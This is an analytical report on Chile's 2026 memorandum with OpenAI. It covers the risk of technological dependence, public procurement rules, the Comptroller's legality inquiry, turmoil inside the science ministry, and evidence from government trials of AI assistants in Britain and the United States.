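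On the day of the signing, California sued OpenAI over the July incident at Hugging Face, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

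The suit concerns how OpenAI tests its own models, so it has little bearing on whether a ministry should draft letters with ChatGPT. It matters more for security tools. The memorandum mentions Daybreak, an OpenAI application, as a possible part of the state's cybersecurity, according to El Ciudadano's *"Dependencia tecnológica" y "efectos políticos y sociales duraderos"* (2026). A company that helps protect the state's networks may learn where they are weak, so Chile should examine the company's record much more closely before buying such a tool than before buying a writing assistant.

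The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who won Chile's national prize for applied and technological sciences, asked, "Does Chile want to depend technologically on a company with so little ethics?" Grupo de Diarios América reported that he hoped Congress or other ministries would take a position. A ministry could address his concern about OpenAI's ethics by choosing another company, but it would then depend on that company instead.

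#### Does Chile lack a strategy?

Chile has an AI policy that runs until 2031, and Etcheverry herself presented its latest version. Her complaint about a missing strategy therefore makes more sense if she meant that nobody has decided which AI services the state should buy, which it should build, and which it must be able to run without outside help. Until someone does, the ministry is likely to work on whatever companies offer it.

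#### Who sets the priorities

El Mostrador's column *OpenAI en Chile* (2026) similarly argues that Chile, in its hurry to modernise, could give a corporation too much influence over priorities that public decisions should set. It considers this a greater danger than using OpenAI's tools. El Ciudadano reported that Benjamín Álvarez, US correspondent of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, said memoranda like this one are often the beginning of deeper relations between governments and technology suppliers.

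This could happen without any bad faith on OpenAI's part. Suppose a hospital's waiting list has some patients on it twice and the wrong telephone number for others. The best first step is to correct the list, which the hospital can probably do with software it already owns. But OpenAI's staff know language models, so they may well suggest a chatbot that tells patients where they are on the list. Because the list would still have errors, the chatbot would give patients wrong answers.

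The science ministry can turn down such a suggestion, but only if someone at the monthly meetings knows enough to propose the duller project. The ministry could invite people from the hospital's records office or CENIA, the national AI centre.

### The replies

In her letter to El Mercurio, Lincolao rejected the charge that Chile would depend on foreign technology. According to CNN Chile, she wrote that the ministry was working "with different partners" to strengthen Chile's own capacity, and that what people develop in Chile should stay there. She also mentioned the agreement with ElevenLabs and the Kyoto Vision, which Chile signed alongside 16 countries.

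Having several partners reduces dependence only if one can replace another. ElevenLabs specialises in artificial voices, so it could hardly replace ChatGPT for a ministry's writing and analysis. An agreement with Google or Anthropic, which also sell leading language models, would support Lincolao's argument much better.

Her promise that Chilean work will stay in Chile is more useful. OpenAI will keep its models, but a ministry can keep the program it builds around them, its instructions to the model and the test questions it uses to check the answers. It can then reuse these with another supplier. No press account of the memorandum mentions who would own them, so the later contracts should specify ownership.

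The UDI deputy Eduardo Cretton congratulated Lincolao on attracting "AI that makes the state more efficient". He is right that delay wastes citizens' time, since better software could shorten queues and forms. But that is a reason to use AI, and it would apply equally to an agreement with one of OpenAI's rivals.

Patricio Cofré of the consultancy EY said the state's use of AI could simplify procedures and improve service for the public. Ignacio Orellana, chief executive of the Chilean robotics and AI company Sistemo, told El Mercurio that developing talent and adopting these tools would raise productivity and help companies bring products to Chilean and foreign markets much faster. Both men work in businesses that could gain from wider use of AI. Orellana's experience is still relevant, because a small company can benefit greatly from a model it could not afford to build. But if the supplier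 later raises its prices, the company can drop the product, while a public office usually has to keep providing its service.

Members of Congress also asked why the ministry had chosen OpenAI, CNN Chile reported. OpenAI's models are among the best available, many officials have probably already used ChatGPT, and the company has a programme for governments and offered a free first stage. These reasons justify talks with OpenAI, but they don't explain why the ministry should meet monthly with it and not with its competitors.

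### How an office becomes dependent

A customer depends on a supplier when leaving has become too expensive or slow to be a real option. This dependence usually develops through a series of small decisions that each seem sensible at the time.

Consider an imaginary public office with 200 officials that awards research grants:

1. **The free trial.** OpenAI gives everyone an account for six months. The office pays nothing, so nobody compares the product with others.
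2. **Habits.** Officials learn which instructions work and save them. Some set up assistants inside ChatGPT that check budgets or draft rejection letters, and new colleagues learn the job with these assistants.
3. **Integrations.** A programmer connects the grants database to OpenAI's models so that each application arrives with a summary. The connection now has to work every morning.
4. **Data formats.** The office builds a search system for 50,000 old applications. An OpenAI model turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which lets the system find texts with similar meanings. Another company's model would produce different numbers, so the office would have to process all 50,000 again if it switched.
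5. **Renewal.** The contract ends, and OpenAI asks for more money. The office could leave, but it would have to retrain its staff, rebuild the connection and the search system, and test everything before the next round of grants.

#### How much more the supplier can charge

Suppose the office pays $30 per user each month, and a rival offers an equally good product at that price for three years. Switching would cost the office $60,000 in work and training.

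If OpenAI raises its monthly price by $8 per user, staying costs the office an extra $57,600 over three years (200 users × 36 months × $8). That is less than the $60,000 cost of switching, so the office stays. If the increase is $10, staying costs an extra $72,000, and the office should leave. The break-even increase is about $8.33 ($60,000 ÷ 200 users ÷ 36 months).

This is a minor problem for an office with one integration. If the office had ten such systems and switching cost $600,000, OpenAI could raise the price by about $83 a month, an increase of nearly three times the original price. So the number of systems an office builds around a model matters more than the subscription.

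#### What limits dependence

Language models are easier to replace than most government software. Officials write instructions for them in ordinary Spanish, which another company's model can usually follow. An office that replaces an old payroll system, by contrast, may have to translate thousands of rules from one program to another.

Coding agents also make it easier to switch from OpenAI to another provider, because they can rewrite much of the code that connects a database to a model. The office could use OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, to help with this.

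AI companies regularly retire old models, and each time the model changes, the office has to check that its letters and summaries are still good. It can run the same tests on a rival's model with little extra work.

Competition also helps. OpenAI has strong rivals, and the price of AI models of a given ability has fallen quickly for several years. A government office benefits from this only if it can switch providers or get the lower prices under its contract.

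A contract could also protect the office with:

- a limit on price rises at renewal
- a right to export conversations, saved instructions and assistants in a format that other programs can read
- several months' notice before OpenAI retires a model
- paid help from OpenAI with a move to another supplier

Officials' habit of relying on one product is harder to address in a contract. The best time to prevent it is the free stage, when the office could give half its staff ChatGPT and the other half a competitor's product, then swap the products after three months. Officials would complain about the swap, but they would learn that they could do their work with either product.

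### What procurement law allows

Chile's public purchasing law applies only to contracts for payment, according to Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.634* (2023), which rewrote large parts of it. The free stage of OpenAI for Chile therefore seems to fall outside the tender rules. Officials would then get used to OpenAI's tools before the law requires anyone to consider a competitor.

When a public body wants to pay for something, it must generally hold a public tender. It can use another procedure only in the cases the law lists, and it must publish its reasons. Amounts in the law are in monthly tax units (UTM), each worth roughly 70,000 pesos, or about $70.

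The imaginary grants office would pay $216,000 (about 3,100 UTM) for 200 accounts over three years. It would normally have to publish the tender at least 20 days before the deadline and have at least three officials judge the offers. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Decreto N° 661* (2024), the regulation that implements the law, requires a generic description of the service. If the office has to mention a brand, it must also accept equivalents. So it could ask for "an assistant that summarises applications in Spanish", but not for ChatGPT alone.

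Suppliers must also show that they have an integrity and business ethics programme, and the office must count this in the scoring. A tender therefore addresses Baeza-Yates's objection to a small extent. However, a company can have a good programme on paper and still behave badly.

#### Direct awards

Diario Oficial lists the permitted grounds for a direct award, a purchase from one supplier without a tender. Several are worth checking against OpenAI:

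| Ground for a direct award | Would it cover OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Only one supplier exists, and there is no reasonable substitute | Hardly, since Google, Anthropic and others sell similar products |
| The body needs a supplier it can trust because of proven experience | Difficult; the service must be indispensable, and no other supplier may offer the same security |
| An emergency | Only in something like a serious cyberattack |
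| Extra services needed to carry out an existing contract | Possibly, after OpenAI has won a first contract |
| A highly specialised service that the body's own staff cannot perform | Possibly for building a complex system, but not for ordinary accounts |

A public body cannot justify a direct award merely because it has already worked with the supplier, for example in a free trial. For purchases above 1,000 UTM (about $70,000), a body that relies on the supplier's proven experience, or claims that only one supplier exists, must first announce that it intends to make a direct award. Competitors then have five working days to ask for a different procedure. The body can refuse, but it must explain why, and a competitor can challenge the decision.

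OpenAI's role may be more likely to grow through extra services. A ministry could hold a fair tender for a small system and later buy additions from the winner without a new competition. Each addition would also make it harder for the ministry to switch suppliers.

#### Small purchases and services from abroad

A public body can spend up to 100 UTM, about $7,000, through a quick procedure that requires at least three quotations. At $30 per account a month, that would pay for about 19 accounts for a year. The law reserves the procedure for smaller and local companies, so OpenAI would presumably need a Chilean reseller. A public body may not split a large purchase into smaller ones to avoid a tender.

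Under another exception, a public body may use three quotations instead of a tender for services that a foreign company must perform outside Chile. OpenAI's models run mostly on computers abroad, so a ministry might argue that ChatGPT qualifies, whatever the size of the purchase. Lawyers could reply that officials in Santiago receive the service in Chile. If the exception applied, the ministry would still have to ask at least two other suppliers for quotations, but it could negotiate and would not have to follow the full tender rules.

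These exceptions make Lincolao's promise of a tender for any commercial relationship more valuable than it first appears.

#### Can OpenAI bid after helping to define the need?

OpenAI could probably still bid in a tender, provided that its contacts with the ministry followed the rules. The Ministerio de Hacienda allows officials to consult possible suppliers before a tender, which would make little sense if every company they consulted were then barred from bidding.

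The conditions are strict for contracts above 5,000 UTM (about $350,000) and for smaller tenders in which the offers are very hard to judge. Tenders for AI systems may well fall into the second group. Officials who need outside information should first ask for it through an open consultation on the state's purchasing website. They may meet suppliers only when this is essential, and they must record the meeting and announce it to other companies that may be interested. The suppliers must register on the state's lobbying platform beforehand.

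The monthly meetings with OpenAI do not fit these rules well. They do not in themselves breach them, because they concern general cooperation and no purchase is under way. But if the ministry copied the joint committee's work into a tender, it would struggle to show that it had treated all bidders equally.

The law also restricts contact between bidders and the officials involved in the award, so the monthly meetings would have to avoid the subject of the tender once it had started. A competitor could take the matter to the Public Procurement Tribunal, which can suspend a tender or a contract. The competitor would have ten working days to sue after learning of the problem. If the contract broke the law's integrity rules, the competitor could ask the tribunal to annul it up to two years after the breach.

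Besides sharing what OpenAI had learned with the other bidders, the ministry could keep the people who meet OpenAI each month from judging the offers. The regulation already encourages public bodies to have different people write the requirements and choose the winner.

A procedure called a competitive innovation dialogue suits this situation better. A public body with a complex need discusses it with several suppliers in stages, narrows down the solutions and then chooses one. OpenAI could take part and give the same advice, but its rivals would also advise the ministry.

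### The alternatives in late 2026

Chile could use several commercial suppliers, run downloadable models or rely on Latam-GPT. It could also combine these options, since one office may have very different tasks.

| Option | Capability | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | Among the best | Free at first, then fees per user or by amount of text | OpenAI sets prices and retires models |
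| Several commercial suppliers | The best model for each task | Similar fees, plus more testing and administration | The state can move work between companies |
| Open-weight models | Some months behind the best | Often no licence fee, but servers and specialists | The state decides where a model runs and how long it keeps it |
| Latam-GPT | Far behind on general tasks | Free model, fairly modest servers | The same, with a Chilean team that can adapt it |

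#### Several suppliers

Buying from at least two companies is probably the best choice for most public offices. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell very capable models, and the best one varies by task and changes every few months.

The technical part of switching suppliers is fairly simple. The grants office could use its own small program to pass each request from its database to a supplier's model. To switch, the programmer would change a setting in that program and run the tests again. For a test, the office could have two models summarise 300 old applications and ask officials to choose the better summary of each without knowing which model wrote it.

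Using two suppliers means two contracts and two security reviews, which is a lot of work for a small ministry. ChileCompra could reduce this work with a framework agreement, in which it chooses several suppliers by tender and publishes their prices and terms in a catalogue. Public bodies have to check this catalogue before holding their own tender.

All three companies are American, however. Using several of them protects Chile if one raises its prices, but not if the US government restricts exports of AI services. Restrictions on Chile seem unlikely while the US government is trying to sell the country more of these services.

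#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so that others can download and run it. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy or raise its price. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers or on rented ones in Chile, where Google and Microsoft already have data centres.

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best commercial ones. An official summarising a regulation or sorting complaints might not notice the gap. The gap matters more for long programming jobs, where a slightly weaker model can make an early mistake and build on it for hours.

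These models are not necessarily cheaper. Renting a server with eight high-end AI chips might cost $15,000 a month, enough to pay for 500 accounts at $30 each. An office with 200 users would pay more for the server than for accounts, even before hiring anyone to maintain it. A shared service for 20,000 officials might save money if one server could handle many users and someone kept it running at night and fixed its security problems.

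A downloaded Chinese model does not by itself send data to China. It may still give slanted answers on subjects such as Taiwan, and some officials will dislike the idea of using one. Companies in other countries also publish open-weight models, so Chile could choose one of those and accept somewhat weaker performance.

#### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT gives Chile the most control, because CENIA has the regional data and people who know how the model was trained. It is also small enough to run cheaply. Its 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, or about 35 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. The compressed model fits on one high-end AI chip but loses some quality.

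Latam-GPT would be a poor replacement for ChatGPT across the government. An office could try it on narrow tasks that depend on local language, such as sorting complaints full of Chilean slang, and compare it with a newer open-weight model. If the newer model did better, CENIA could train it on the same regional data. The first version of Latam-GPT was cheap to make, so Chile could afford to keep some expertise of its own this way while most officials used commercial products.

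## The Comptroller's inquiry and the departures from the science ministry

The Comptroller's inquiry is about whether Lincolao had the legal power to sign the memorandum, not whether Chile should rely on OpenAI. The day after the signing, Jaime Araya, an independent deputy allied with the centre-left party PPD, asked the Comptroller to look into this, according to BioBioChile's *Araya pide a Contraloría revisar legalidad del acuerdo de Lincolao con OpenAI* (2026). He also wants to know which rules would apply to any later contracts.

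Araya has already concluded that Lincolao "exceeded by far" the powers that the constitution and the law give her, Martínez (2026) reported in *Bajo la lupa de la Contraloría*.

### What the Comptroller can do

The Comptroller is independent of the government. Its powers come from the constitution and from Law 10.336, both of which it cites as its legal basis in Contraloría General de la República's *Fija normas de procedimiento sobre rendición de cuentas* (2026). Three of them matter here:

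- **Demanding information.** It can ask any public body for documents and explanations, and can fine officials who do not answer in time.
- **Ruling on legality.** It can issue a legal opinion, called a *dictamen*, which public bodies have to follow.
- **Ordering corrections.** If a public body has acted unlawfully, the Comptroller can tell it to fix the problem or withdraw the act.

The Comptroller also checks some decisions before they take effect, and often sends them back. Chile's heritage service told the investigative news outlet CIPER (2026) about an agreement that had failed this check three times. The service corrected the administrative and legal faults each time, and submitted the fourth version on 8 May 2026. The memorandum with OpenAI involves no money, so it presumably did not need a prior check. That would explain why the review began only after Araya complained.

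The Comptroller may not judge whether a lawful decision was wise. If Lincolao had the power to sign, the Comptroller cannot object that Google would have been a better partner or that the ministry should have asked for more. It has no authority over OpenAI, and it cannot dismiss a minister. Only the president, or Congress through impeachment, can do that.

### Did Lincolao have the power to sign?

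At least most of what the memorandum covers probably falls within the science ministry's job, which is to promote science, technology and innovation. Mentoring startups and trying out AI in the ministry's own administration both fit easily.

The science ministry's authority to train civil servants across the state is more doubtful. The government's digital office belongs to the finance ministry, which also took on AI training under the 2024 action plan. If the science ministry chose tools for hospitals or municipalities, it would be doing other bodies' work. But under the memorandum those bodies would decide whether to join, so Araya's "by far" looks like an exaggeration.

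In April 2026 the Comptroller published a resolution authorising the head of its own Data and Artificial Intelligence Centre to sign agreements, and even memoranda, in the centre's field (Contraloría General de la República, 2026). Without such a delegation, a middle-ranking official who signed one could be exceeding his powers. Lincolao heads her ministry and needs no delegation from anyone inside it, so her case depends on what the ministry itself has the power to do.

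The Comptroller could end the inquiry by accepting the agreement as it is, asking for a missing formality, such as a resolution approving it, or accepting it but limiting what the ministry does for other public bodies. A finding that the minister had no power to sign would be the most damaging, though even then the ministry could withdraw without owing OpenAI anything. The Comptroller seems more likely to require a missing formality or limit later projects.

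### What the Comptroller asked

The Comptroller's legal division sent the request, dated 18 November. The ministry must hand over the documents related to the agreement and explain what part its lawyers played, according to Martínez, who cites ADN Radio.

The question about the lawyers may be the harder one to answer. The ministry can send their opinion if they wrote one before the trip to San Francisco, but if they first saw the text afterwards, it will have to defend a document that its minister signed without their advice. Lincolao has said that the foreign ministry reviewed the text, and a dated record of that review would help her, although the foreign ministry cannot give the science ministry powers that the law does not.

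Araya welcomed the request. 24 Horas quotes him as saying that he had been very critical of both "the form and the substance" of the agreement.

### Has the ministry replied?

Neither a reply from the ministry nor a ruling was public by 5 December. The ministry had ten working days to reply, ending on 2 December if the count began on 18 November, as Martínez reports, or on 4 December if it began on 20 November, when the news broke.

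The ministry may have answered without making its answer public, or it may have asked for more time, as it did in 2023 when the same legal division questioned it on another matter. According to a letter to the Comptroller, *Complementa Informe, acompaña antecedentes y solicita audiencia* (Etcheverry Escudero, 2023), the Comptroller granted an extension and the ministry answered on 25 April. The matter was still open eleven weeks later, on 11 July, when the minister sent more material and asked for a hearing. The minister was Aisén Etcheverry, who now criticises the agreement with OpenAI.

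A ruling could easily take until well into 2027. No press reports suggest that the Comptroller has suspended the agreement, so the joint committee can presumably start meeting in the meantime. The committee would be sensible to begin with work that clearly belongs to the ministry, because a ruling could undo anything more ambitious.

Lincolao has meanwhile defended the agreement in public. Her letter to El Mercurio appeared after the Comptroller's request, as CNN Chile noted, but it was mostly about data and technological dependence and does not count as an answer to the Comptroller.

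### Is the full text public?

The ministry does not seem to have published the three-page agreement. El Mercurio has quoted parts of its copy, and OpenAI has described the agreement in an announcement, but other Chileans cannot check either account against the full text.

Calls to publish the agreement came almost at once. A column in El Mostrador asked Lincolao to show what she had signed. It argued that signing first and finding out later may work in business, where people risk their own money, but that in government everyone's information is at risk. Yeomans asked for the complete text and its annexes. The British government published its own memorandum with OpenAI in full, so the company can evidently accept publication.

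#### What the transparency law requires

Chile's transparency law, Law 20.285 of 2008, lists what public bodies must publish on their websites without being asked, including their purchase contracts. A memorandum that involves no purchase may not be on that list, so the ministry has not necessarily broken the law by keeping it off its website.

Under the other part, anyone can ask a public body for a document. The body has 20 working days to answer and can take ten more in difficult cases. A journalist who asked for the memorandum on 17 November might not get an answer until 16 December, even if the ministry kept to the normal limit.

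If the ministry refused, the journalist could complain to the Transparency Council (Consejo para la Transparencia), which can order the ministry to release a document. The council guarantees access to public information and monitors compliance, according to its *Memoria Institucional 2025* (2026).

#### How the confidentiality clause fits in

Araya said the confidentiality clauses worried him "in the extreme". He argued that transparency should prevail when a public body makes a direct agreement with a multinational company without first going through a purchasing process.

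The law largely supports him, because the clause alone cannot make a document secret. But two of the legal grounds for secrecy could apply to the ministry's work with OpenAI.

The first protects a company's commercial rights. The ministry would have to tell OpenAI about any request that affected those rights. If OpenAI objected, the ministry would have to withhold the document until the council decided. OpenAI might win if the document described an unreleased product or a discount it had not offered to other customers. It would have a very weak case for withholding the memorandum itself, because it has already announced the main terms and a newspaper has quoted others.

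The second covers discussions before a decision. The ministry could probably withhold a draft of the joint committee's work plan while the committee was still arguing about it. Once the ministry had adopted the plan, it would have to release both the plan and the reasons behind it.

The ministry could end most of this argument by publishing the three-page text on its website. It would lose little by doing so, unless the text contains something embarrassing that El Mercurio missed.

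Later contracts should be easier to find because the law requires public bodies to publish them, but compliance is uneven. *Reporte Administracion Central 2025* (2025) covers a check of central government websites in October 2025. Budgets and public purchasing scored lowest among the required subjects, below 75%, so a Chilean who wants to know what a ministry pays for ChatGPT may have to ask for the contract.

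### Action in Congress

Individual deputies have done most of the work so far, through Araya's complaint and the written questions from Yeomans that CNN Chile reported.

No committee seems to have held a hearing on the agreement, and no formal reply to Yeomans has been reported. Deputies can go further and summon a minister to answer questions in the chamber, which takes a third of the members, or 52 of 155. The opposition probably has the votes if it stays together, but it may prefer to wait for the Comptroller, since a ruling against Lincolao would give it much better questions to ask.

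### The crisis inside the ministry

The science ministry had just lost its second-ranking official when it received the Comptroller's request. Cooperativa's *Contraloría pidió que el Gobierno aclare alcances de su acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026) mentions the dismissals and the resignation alongside the inquiry. The departures and the inquiry have different causes, but many of the same people have to deal with both.

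The ministry has had three people in charge of its undersecretariat since Kast took office in March:

| Undersecretary | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rafael Araos | March to May 2026 | Resigned on 11 May |
| Carolina Rossi | Acting at first, permanent from 16 June | Resigned; Kast accepted on 19 November |
| Carolina Calvo | From 19 November | Acting |

Araos was the first undersecretary to leave Kast's government, after two months, according to El Mercurio's *Tengo una visión técnica y estratégica* (2026). Rossi held the permanent post for five months and three days.

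#### The dismissals

By the end of October, the conflict between Lincolao and Rossi had led to the first dismissals and a complaint under the Karin Law, Chile's law on workplace harassment. Rossi was already considering whether to stay, according to El Mostrador's *La Moneda interviene Ministerio de Ciencia* (2026). The presidency chose Calvo, a former economy adviser under presidents Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera, to deal with the conflict. Cooperativa reported that Lincolao's and Rossi's camps interpreted her arrival differently.

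More dismissals followed while Lincolao was in the United States to sign the agreement with OpenAI. Rossi was acting minister that week, but according to El Mercurio, nobody had told her that people she trusted were about to lose their jobs. She wrote in an internal email that she disagreed with the decision and called the way it was done "not very ethical".

Lincolao denied that Rossi had been uninformed, saying that Rossi and Calvo, then acting undersecretary, had discussed the matter the day before. In 24 Horas' *Me veo obligada a dar este detalle* (2026), she gave a separate reason for each of the three dismissals: a theft investigation, a case under the Karin Law and poor management. She said no other staff would be affected. The ministry confirmed to El Mercurio that two Karin Law complaints were in progress.

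The ministry's two most senior officials disagreed about whether one of them knew of a decision made while she was in charge. It is hard to tell from outside who is right about the conversation.

#### Rossi's resignation

Rossi handed in her letter on the morning of 18 November, the date on the Comptroller's request. She told El Mercurio that she and the minister came from "very different worlds" and disagreed strongly on how to make policy. She said she had left voluntarily after thinking about it for weeks. She mentions neither the dismissals nor OpenAI in the reasons reported in Puranoticia's *Exsubsecretaria Rossi explica los motivos de su renuncia* (2026), so her departure is not evidence of a dispute about the agreement.

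It still matters for the agreement because the undersecretary runs a Chilean ministry's internal administration, which is where the work with OpenAI is supposed to start. If the committee wanted to test an AI tool on grant paperwork, for example, the undersecretary's staff would probably have to choose the files, free up the officials and approve any spending.

The undersecretariat may also have to respond to the Comptroller. In 2023 its legal division wrote the ministry's first answer. If the ministry works the same way now, the response is the responsibility of an office whose head left the day after the date on the request.

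Calvo trained in business and came from the president's team of advisers, originally to serve as Rossi's chief of staff. Her links to the presidency could help her get decisions made. But Kast has not announced a permanent undersecretary, and an acting official may hesitate to commit staff to a long project that her successor could drop.

#### Lincolao's position

The government has sent mixed signals about the minister. Its spokesman, Gonzalo Arenas, admitted that the ministry had not worked as expected and said the government had tried to help it with communications and administration (Schüller Gamboa, *Arenas por Ministerio de Ciencia*, 2026). He would not confirm whether Kast planned to change the cabinet (CNN Chile, *Vocero de Gobierno admite problemas en el Ministerio de Ciencia*, 2026).

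A few days later Interior Minister Claudio Alvarado, standing in for Kast during his trip to Asia, met Lincolao to discuss the ministry's problems. He said afterwards that she had the government's full backing and that he had not reprimanded her. CNN Chile's *Carlos Larraín (RN) defiende a la ministra Lincolao* (2026) reported that Larraín, a former leader of the centre-right party RN, also defended her and called Arenas "hesitant".

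Lincolao blamed "resistance to change" and said "these things happen", according to El Mostrador's *Son cosas que ocurren* (2026). She pointed to her 30-year career and described her relationship with the presidency as excellent.

Lincolao was still minister in late November, and no news of a replacement has appeared since. If Kast replaced her, the memorandum would remain in place, but the new minister would have little reason to spend time on it. Lincolao negotiated and signed it, and she has been its main defender in Chile. The ministry has not announced who else will represent it on the joint committee.

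## Putting AI into public offices and training civil servants

The ministry's representative on the joint committee will first have to choose which paperwork to start with, then teach officials to catch the AI's mistakes. Trials in Britain and the United States suggest that most officials like these tools and feel they work faster with them, but there is much less evidence that their offices get more done.

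### Choosing the tasks

In its guidelines for AI in the public sector, the science ministry already sensibly asks public bodies to assess first whether AI is the most suitable technology for the need (MinCiencia, 2023). If hundreds of researchers write in to ask when a grant competition closes, for example, the ministry should probably put the date at the top of its website.

A good first task for AI is one that officials do often, that is mostly text, and where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm. Examples include summarising research reports and drafting replies to routine letters. Deciding who gets a grant would be a poor first task, because a mistake might be hard to spot and could make a researcher lose two years of work.

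### Training and checking

The parties want training that fits each person's job. A lawyer would practise checking whether a cited article of law exists, and a grants officer comparing a summary with the application.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions found in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) that most users had taught themselves by trial and error and wanted training for their own roles. In another British department, staff found the formal courses too general. Those who spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with the tool, though the practice may not be the cause, since keen users probably practise more.

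If OpenAI taught 20 officials in the "train the trainer" workshops that Schock mentions, and each official then taught two groups of 25 colleagues, 1,000 colleagues would be trained. The Department for Work and Pensions found that demonstrations by colleagues did much to get people interested, which is a reason to choose trainers from ordinary offices as well as the IT department.

Officials most need practice in checking AI output. Before and after the course, an instructor could give each official ten AI-written summaries, three of them with a planted error such as a wrong date or an invented source, and count how many errors the official finds. The summaries should be based on invented files to keep citizens' data out of the course.

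Keeping a person responsible means that a named official approves each result and can explain and correct it. An official who has to approve 40 letters an hour has 90 seconds for each, enough to read a short letter but not the file behind it. The ministry would have to set a workload that leaves time for real checks, which would use up part of the time the AI saves.

### What the trials found

The main British evidence comes from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel that runs largely on OpenAI's models. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest trial, in 12 public organisations. Two of these, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Business and Trade, also published their own evaluations, the latter in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In the United States,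 the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania reports that it tested ChatGPT with advice from Carnegie Mellon University researchers.

| Trial | Design | Sample | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, September to December 2024 | Survey of users, no comparison group | 20,000 licences, 7,115 replies | Users' estimates of time saved | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions, October 2024 to March 2025 | Survey of users and non-users | 1,716 users, 2,535 non-users | Survey answers, adjusted for differences between the groups | 19 minutes a day |
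| Department for Business and Trade, October to December 2024 | Diaries, interviews and a few timed tests | 1,000 licences, 32% returned a diary | Estimated hours saved per task, less extra work | Savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, one year | Repeated surveys and an exit survey | 175 staff in 14 agencies | Users' estimates of time saved | 95 minutes a day |

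#### The 26 minutes

Users in the cross-government survey chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. About one user in six noticed no clear saving.

Only 36% of the licence holders answered. If all the others had saved nothing, the average saving would fall to about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, because around 80% of licence holders were active users. However, a single use in 30 days counted as active. The true average is probably somewhere between nine and 26 minutes.

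#### The best comparison

The Department for Work and Pensions' study has the strongest design of the four because the department also surveyed people without Copilot. It then used regression to estimate what difference Copilot made between people of similar age, job and enthusiasm for AI. Users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

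But the department gave out licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often to volunteers, and measured nothing before the trial began. It says its adjustments may not remove all the differences between the two groups. The 19 minutes are an average across eight routine tasks, two of which had larger savings (26 minutes for searches and 25 for emails), so the figure is only a rough guide to how much time an official saves in a day. Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public, did not take part.

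#### Timed tests

The Department for Business and Trade went further than the others in checking its users' estimates. It asked users to record each task for a week, and counted the time as a loss if they had thrown the result away or done the task only because they had Copilot. After this correction, the average saving fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5 on brainstorming and from 2 hours to 0.6 on data analysis, while people lost time using Copilot for scheduling.

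The department then watched a few people work, some with Copilot and some without:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only 11 people took part, so the exact numbers mean little. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, especially with spreadsheets, so the bad results for slides and Excel are probably out of date. The result for summaries is more useful to the science ministry, because summarising is a large part of its work and newer models should do it at least as well.

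#### Pennsylvania

Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has 'real promise' as he unveils pilot program* (2025) reports that participants used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and estimated that this saved them 95 minutes. Taken literally, the estimate means they did 130 minutes' worth of work in 35. For 175 people, the saving would equal the working time of about 35 full-time staff.

The survey figure is hard to believe as an average, though some individuals may well have saved that much. A gain that large should shorten backlogs, which would be much better evidence than an exit survey. Participants still had to correct errors, invented facts and bias in the AI's answers, according to Government Technology.

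Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 employees of its executive branch (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If every employee gets an account at the same time, the state will have no comparison group for measuring how ChatGPT affects their work.

#### OpenAI's examples

OpenAI prefers to cite results from single tasks. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), it writes that Georgia's tax department used to take up to two weeks to digitise a form and now takes 15 minutes. Such a figure is more convincing than a survey because someone can check the dates. However, OpenAI sells to more than a million government employees, so it can choose its best cases.

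#### Chile and Latin America

No comparable trial seems to have appeared from a public office in Chile or elsewhere in Latin America. *ILIA 2025* (2025), a regional AI index from ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America, includes a report on the broader subject of generative AI and labour productivity in Chile. Some Chilean municipalities can use REVI, a pair of AI assistants for building permits, one for applicants and one for the officials who review the plans. REVI would suit a trial because every permit has a start and an end date.

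Chile's productivity commission, CNEP (2025), has warned that access to AI does not guarantee better public management. It said a tool could be "underused or misapplied" without skilled people, investment and research. CNEP is studying how AI affects productivity in Chile.

### Why people feel faster when output stays the same

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But the evaluation could have missed an improvement, because productivity was not one of its key aims, the department collected little data on it, and it interviewed only six of those colleagues.

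There are still good reasons to expect a gap between what people report and what an office produces. One is that people have to guess how long a task would have taken without the AI, and someone who enjoys the tool or wants to keep the licence is likely to guess high. In the British diaries, users reported saving time on data analysis, but in the timed tests the people with Copilot were slower at it.

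People may also base their estimates of time saved on the days when the tool helped most. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that users in the Business and Trade trial averaged only 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Using Copilot to summarize a meeting might save that much time, but using it to write a short email would not.

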